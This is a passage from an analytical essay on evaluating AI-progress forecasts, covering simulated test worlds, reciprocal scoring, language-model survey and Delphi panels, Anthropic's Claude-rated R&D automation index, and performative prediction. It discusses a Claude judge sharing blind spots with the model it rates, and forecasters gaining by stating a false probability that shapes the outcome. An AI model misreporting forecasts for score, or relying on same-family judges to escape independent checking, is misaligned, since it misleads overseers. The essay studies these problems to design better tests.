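The same thing happens when an experimenter tests a log-linear forecaster, who fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, in log-linear worlds. Suppose the forecaster has 13 measurements, one every quarter for three years, and uses the textbook formula to give an 80 percent interval for a measurement one year after the last. If the truth is a straight line with independent, normally distributed noise, her interval will have exactly 80 percent coverage for any doubling time, starting level and amount of noise. The forecaster therefore cannot fail the test, even if the experimenter simulates ten thousand histories with doubling times from three months to two years and believes the test is varied and demanding.

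A modest bend in the trend can change the result. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1.5 to 3 doublings a year over the three years and keeps rising at the same rate. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the outcome will average 1.3 doublings above the fitted line, and coverage will fall to about 26 percent.

### Other people's worlds

The obvious remedy is to simulate the truth with a generator that differs from the forecaster's model in the assumptions that matter. Researchers who simulate physical measurements often generate the data on a finer grid than they use for the analysis. This prevents grid errors from cancelling, but the data and the analysis still share the same physics. In a testbed for AI forecasts, simulating a new model every week instead of every quarter would be similarly superficial. The twin experiments with weather and ocean models showed that a method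 can look much better when the truth comes from a model closely related to the forecaster's.

Forecasters who disagree could be scored against truths simulated from each other's beliefs. One forecaster in the earlier examples expects the time horizon to double every seven months, and another gives equal probability to seven and four months. A third might be sure of four months. The first and third each have an average CRPS of 0.28 doublings at one year in worlds that match their own beliefs, and 1.02 in worlds that match the other's. The second scores 0.47 in both kinds of world, which is worse than the forecaster whose beliefs match the world but better than the one whose beliefs don't.

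But opponents have a reason to supply unfair worlds. Someone could write a generator in which a coin toss determines whether progress stops or doubles its pace on the day after the forecast. Because the experimenter has the generator's code, she can calculate the expected score of a forecaster who knows the code and sees the same data, and count only how much worse other forecasters do. In the coin-toss world, even the best possible forecaster has to give each future a 50 percent chance, so the opponent gains nothing from the trick. The experimenter can also use the backtest from the previous section to reject generators whose past looks nothing like the real record.

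A world can also stop being independent after people have used it a few times. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a method on the same simulated histories and keeps the one with the best score. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the winner will look about 0.037 better than average by luck alone. Sealed worlds prevent this because the experimenter keeps the histories and the generator's settings secret until the forecasters have submitted their probabilities, and uses each set of worlds only once. Public test data can't provide the same protection, which is why ClimateBench v2.0 has to rely on developers' declarations about their training data.

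### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Some questions can never be answered by observation, such as how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that no government adopted. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasters on such questions by how well they predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If everyone expects the others to work out the most accurate answer they can, the best way to predict them is to do the same. On questions with known answers, forecasts made under this method were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring.

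The difficulty comes when a forecaster knows something that the group doesn't. Suppose she has good reason to believe that an event has a 70 percent chance, but expects the group's median forecast to be 40 percent. If she is scored by squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for stating 70 percent and none for stating 40 percent. Scoring her against the real outcome with the Brier score would give her an equally large incentive to state 70 percent. If the true chance is 70 percent, her expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 percent and 0.30 for stating 40 percent.

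In principle, a group could also agree to answer 50 percent to everything, and all its members would get perfect scores. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the groups apart and by including questions that will have real answers. With simulated truth, an experimenter could also give all the forecasters the same misleading clue, such as a benchmark whose scores developers have inflated, and see whether reciprocal scoring leads the groups to the truth or only to the same mistake.

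### Language models in place of people

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents, which would be a cheap way to simulate a public for testing social forecasts. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of 45 language models with people's real answers from 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices and political opinions. A model scores 100 for perfectly predicting how people's answers divide between the options, and 0 for assuming that every option is equally popular.

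The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. That score is roughly equivalent to predicting a 58 to 42 split on a question where people split 70 to 30. Ten models scored below 0. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people differ. Larger models did better, so 2026 models may well score higher than those in the study.

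In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues argue that researchers should always validate synthetic answers and behaviour against human ones. They ran their benchmark's eleven tests on nine language models, using 20 sources of human data. The models often answered too consistently, used too little of the response scale and distorted the relationships between personality traits. Doing well on one test did not guarantee doing well on another. For example, a synthetic survey about a cheaper overnight electricity tariff might get the average interest right but miss that some households have nowhere to charge a car at home.

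Such a generator could mislead a testbed by making synthetic respondents too consistent. Suppose 20 percent of people change their answer when asked the same question again, but the synthetic respondents never do. A forecaster who knows this and forecasts 20 percent will get a Brier score of 0.04 on every synthetic respondent. A language model with the same bias as the generator might forecast 2 percent and score 0.0004. The test would rank the two in the wrong order. A second language model acting as judge might not flag the result, and only a comparison with people would correct it.

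### Estimating the results of AI agents

The Delphi method is a way of combining expert judgement. Experts make independent estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's numbers and reasons, and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with a language model playing five roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. (This is not the Lorenz of the early weather experiments.)

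They tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models with tools for acting on a computer. They hid one success rate at a time, gave the panel the remaining results and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. The panel made only one round of estimates in this test. The table shows the results for the two main models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points.

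| Benchmark | Correlation with true rate, GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1 | Error from averaging the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

This part of the study takes its truth from actual runs of the agents, so it is not circular. Memory does not explain the accuracy either. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench results without any other information, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

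But the correlations overstate how well the panels would forecast. BountyBench includes three types of task, and agents that fix most security flaws find very few of them unaided. Predicting the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a type the panels' average correlation was only 0.71. Most of the hidden rates also lay between rates that the panel could see. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed all the others, and forecasting next year's best AI system usually means predicting a result that is similarly better than any seen so far.

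The panels were also much better at giving a single number than at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true rate in 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals. A risk analyst who did so could badly underestimate the chance of an extreme result.

The method is harder to check in its intended use, because Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how often attackers would succeed with help from an AI system of a given ability. For these quantities, they compared the panels with human experts. In one study of ransomware, different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the group discussion, the gap between roles fell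 to 0.5 points and the gap between models to 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore far from five independent experts, and close agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

One question in that study shows how agreement can remove a correct answer. It was about the average ransom from victims who pay. The experts' worksheet put this at $550,000 before any help from AI, and gave a payment rate of 30 percent. On each model, four of the five roles multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. One role played by Opus 4.1 read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary showed that its answer was far above the others, the role moved to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier.

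The human experts had understood the question as intended throughout. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap between the panels' answers and the humans' to the ambiguous wording, reworded the question and ran it again. Every role's first estimate was then within 6 percent of $550,000. Without the human answers, the agreement among the Opus roles could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they were right.

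### Claude as a judge of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's proposed scale from 0 to 5.

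At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic reported that 26 percent of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. No area reached level 5, full autonomy.

A separate model does not amount to an independent judge if it shares the first one's blind spots. Both might, for example, give too little credit to the person who noticed that an experiment was worth running. Suppose the judge wrongly puts 10 percent of less automated tasks at level 4 and misses 10 percent of the tasks that belong there. If the true share is *t*, the index will report

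0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*)

and a reported 26 percent will mean that the true share is 20 percent.

February's figure limits how large this error can be. A judge that wrongly promoted 10 percent of tasks would have reported at least 10 percent in February, too. If Anthropic applied the same standard in both months, most of the rise is probably real. But borderline cases may have become much more common by August, when more than 90 percent of the work was at least at the "collaborates" level, and people can disagree about whether Claude collaborated on a task or led it.

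BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. To reduce that risk, outsiders could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. A manageable sample of 400 tasks would give a 95 percent interval of about 4 points either side of a 26 percent share.

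Surveying Anthropic's own staff would be a weaker check. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the survey's framing and METR's earlier finding that people rarely give calibrated answers to such questions.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data, and have them monitor measurements like the index. Outside judges can reach different conclusions from the same material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had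 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was still not fully independent of Anthropic, which supplied the private data and had the right to remove non-public information from the published review.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The remaining problem is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even if the generator, the forecaster and the judge have nothing in common. If an official forecast predicts a high wheat price, farmers may plant more, and the price may fall. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast can be correct when people react to it. Simon (1954) asked the same about elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Some voters may join the predicted winner, and others may rally to the predicted loser.

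Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Let *p* be the published probability of an event and *q* the true probability after people have read it. When *p* is 0, *q* can't be lower than *p*, and when *p* is 1, *q* can't be higher. If *q* changes without jumps as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some value of *p*, which is the self-consistent forecast.

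If people react to a forecast only when it reaches a threshold, there may be no forecast that remains correct once it is published. Suppose a government takes precautions against an accident only if the published probability is at least 50 percent. The chance of the accident is 10 percent with precautions and 80 percent without them. Any forecast below 50 percent will then be too low, and any forecast of 50 percent or more will be too high.

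Even if a self-consistent forecast exists, a proper score may not reward it. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that some company will fully automate its AI research by the end of next year, and that higher forecasts attract more investment, so that

*q* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*

The self-consistent forecast is 40 percent, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The table splits the expected Brier score into forecast error and chance, as in the section on scores.

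| Published probability | True probability | Forecast error, (*p* − *q*)² | Chance, *q*(1 − *q*) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected score simplifies to 0.20 + 0.1*p*, so the forecaster does best by stating 0, even though the event will then happen 20 percent of the time. Her forecast is wrong, but it discourages investment and so makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers her expected score by more than the error raises it. A calibration check over many such questions would reveal the error, since a fifth of the events she gave no chance would happen.

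The logarithmic score rules out a forecast of 0 because the penalty would be infinite if the event happened, but an honest forecast still doesn't get the best expected score. The best forecast is about 18 percent, and the event would then happen 29 percent of the time.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this feedback in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes a stable prediction, which is the best response to the data it produces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest expected error once its effect on the data is included. In the example, 40 percent is stable and 0 is optimal.

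They also showed when repeated retraining leads to a stable prediction. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0 and each year publishes the frequency that her previous forecast produced. Her forecast will move from 0 to 20, 30, 35 and 37.5 percent, halving the distance to 40 percent each time. It converges because a change in the forecast moves the true probability by only half as much. If people reacted strongly enough, her forecasts could keep overshooting.

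Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* whether a better score could solve the problem. They proved that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scores bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. No score can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

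An exponential score illustrates the yes-or-no result. With *o* defined as in the Brier score, pay the forecaster

e^(*kp*) × [1 + *k*(*o* − *p*)]

This is a proper score when forecasts have no influence. In the investment example, the forecast with the highest expected payment is 0.4 + 1/*k*, which is 50 percent for *k* = 10 and 42 percent for *k* = 50. But the stakes vary enormously. With *k* = 50, the factor in front of the bracket is almost 500 million times as large for a forecast of 80 percent as for one of 40 percent, so a few confident forecasts would dominate any average.

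### A simulated world that reacts

A test whose truth is fixed in advance can't detect any of this. Suppose an experimenter simulates an event with a 40 percent probability and saves the outcomes before anyone makes a forecast. A forecaster who states 40 percent will have an expected Brier score of 0.24, and one who states 0 will have 0.40. In a world that reacts to forecasts, the same forecasts would score 0.24 and 0.20. The fixed test therefore shows a large advantage for the honest forecaster, even though stating 0 would score better in the reacting world.

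To test whether a forecast changes the outcome, the experimenter has to feed it into the simulation. She would run a simulated history up to "today", show the published probability to simulated investors, companies and officials, and let the history continue. She would also continue the same history without publishing anything. Over many runs, the difference between the two versions would give the forecast's effect. The Freeciv benchmark doesn't measure this effect, because its computer players never receive the language models' predictions.

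She can also use reruns to remove the incentive to lie. After publishing a forecast, she can continue each history twice with that same forecast and apply the two-rerun estimate of forecast error from the section on scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict. In the example, the expected estimate is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 percent and 0 for a forecast of 40 percent.

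The experimenter still has to decide how strongly the simulated people react. If she uses language models to simulate the investors and then tests one as the forecaster, the problem of shared habits also returns.

### Do AI forecasts influence AI development?

For this to matter in practice, a published forecast would have to change people's beliefs, those beliefs would have to change decisions about money, staff or regulation, and those decisions would have to change the pace of progress. There is some evidence for the first step, but much less for the others.

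The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner. This is his impression, and the study mainly measured past progress.

Anthropic thinks that publishing some information can speed up its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says that revealing what drives the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. But this information is about how to make progress, which helps a competitor in a way that a predicted date does not. McCandlish also says that the information was commercially sensitive, so the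 company had another reason to withhold it.

Forecasts could also slow development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The company expects its automation figures to change if developers coordinate. Concern about where AI was heading presumably contributed to his appeal, but this evidence doesn't link the appeal to a particular published forecast. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but most of the period it covered came before September, so the finding doesn't show that the appeal failed.

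Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, is a stronger precedent. Chip makers used it to set shared targets for their equipment suppliers, which is probably part of why it came true. AI developers have no comparable joint schedule based on the time horizon, although investors and managers may well plan around its trend.

It would be difficult to measure how much a forecast changes the pace of AI progress. A striking new model changes forecasts and investment at the same time, so investment may rise after a forecast without the forecast having caused it. The effect could also be too small to detect, since Epoch AI's interval for the acceleration of 2024 is too wide to reveal a forecast that raised the pace by 5 percent.

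Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and it changes which forecast scores best. If higher forecasts made the event less likely, with *q* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, the self-consistent forecast would again be 40 percent, but the best forecast under the Brier score would be 42.5 percent instead of 0. An experimenter who doesn't know how people will react can run the test with positive, negative and no feedback and report the three results separately.
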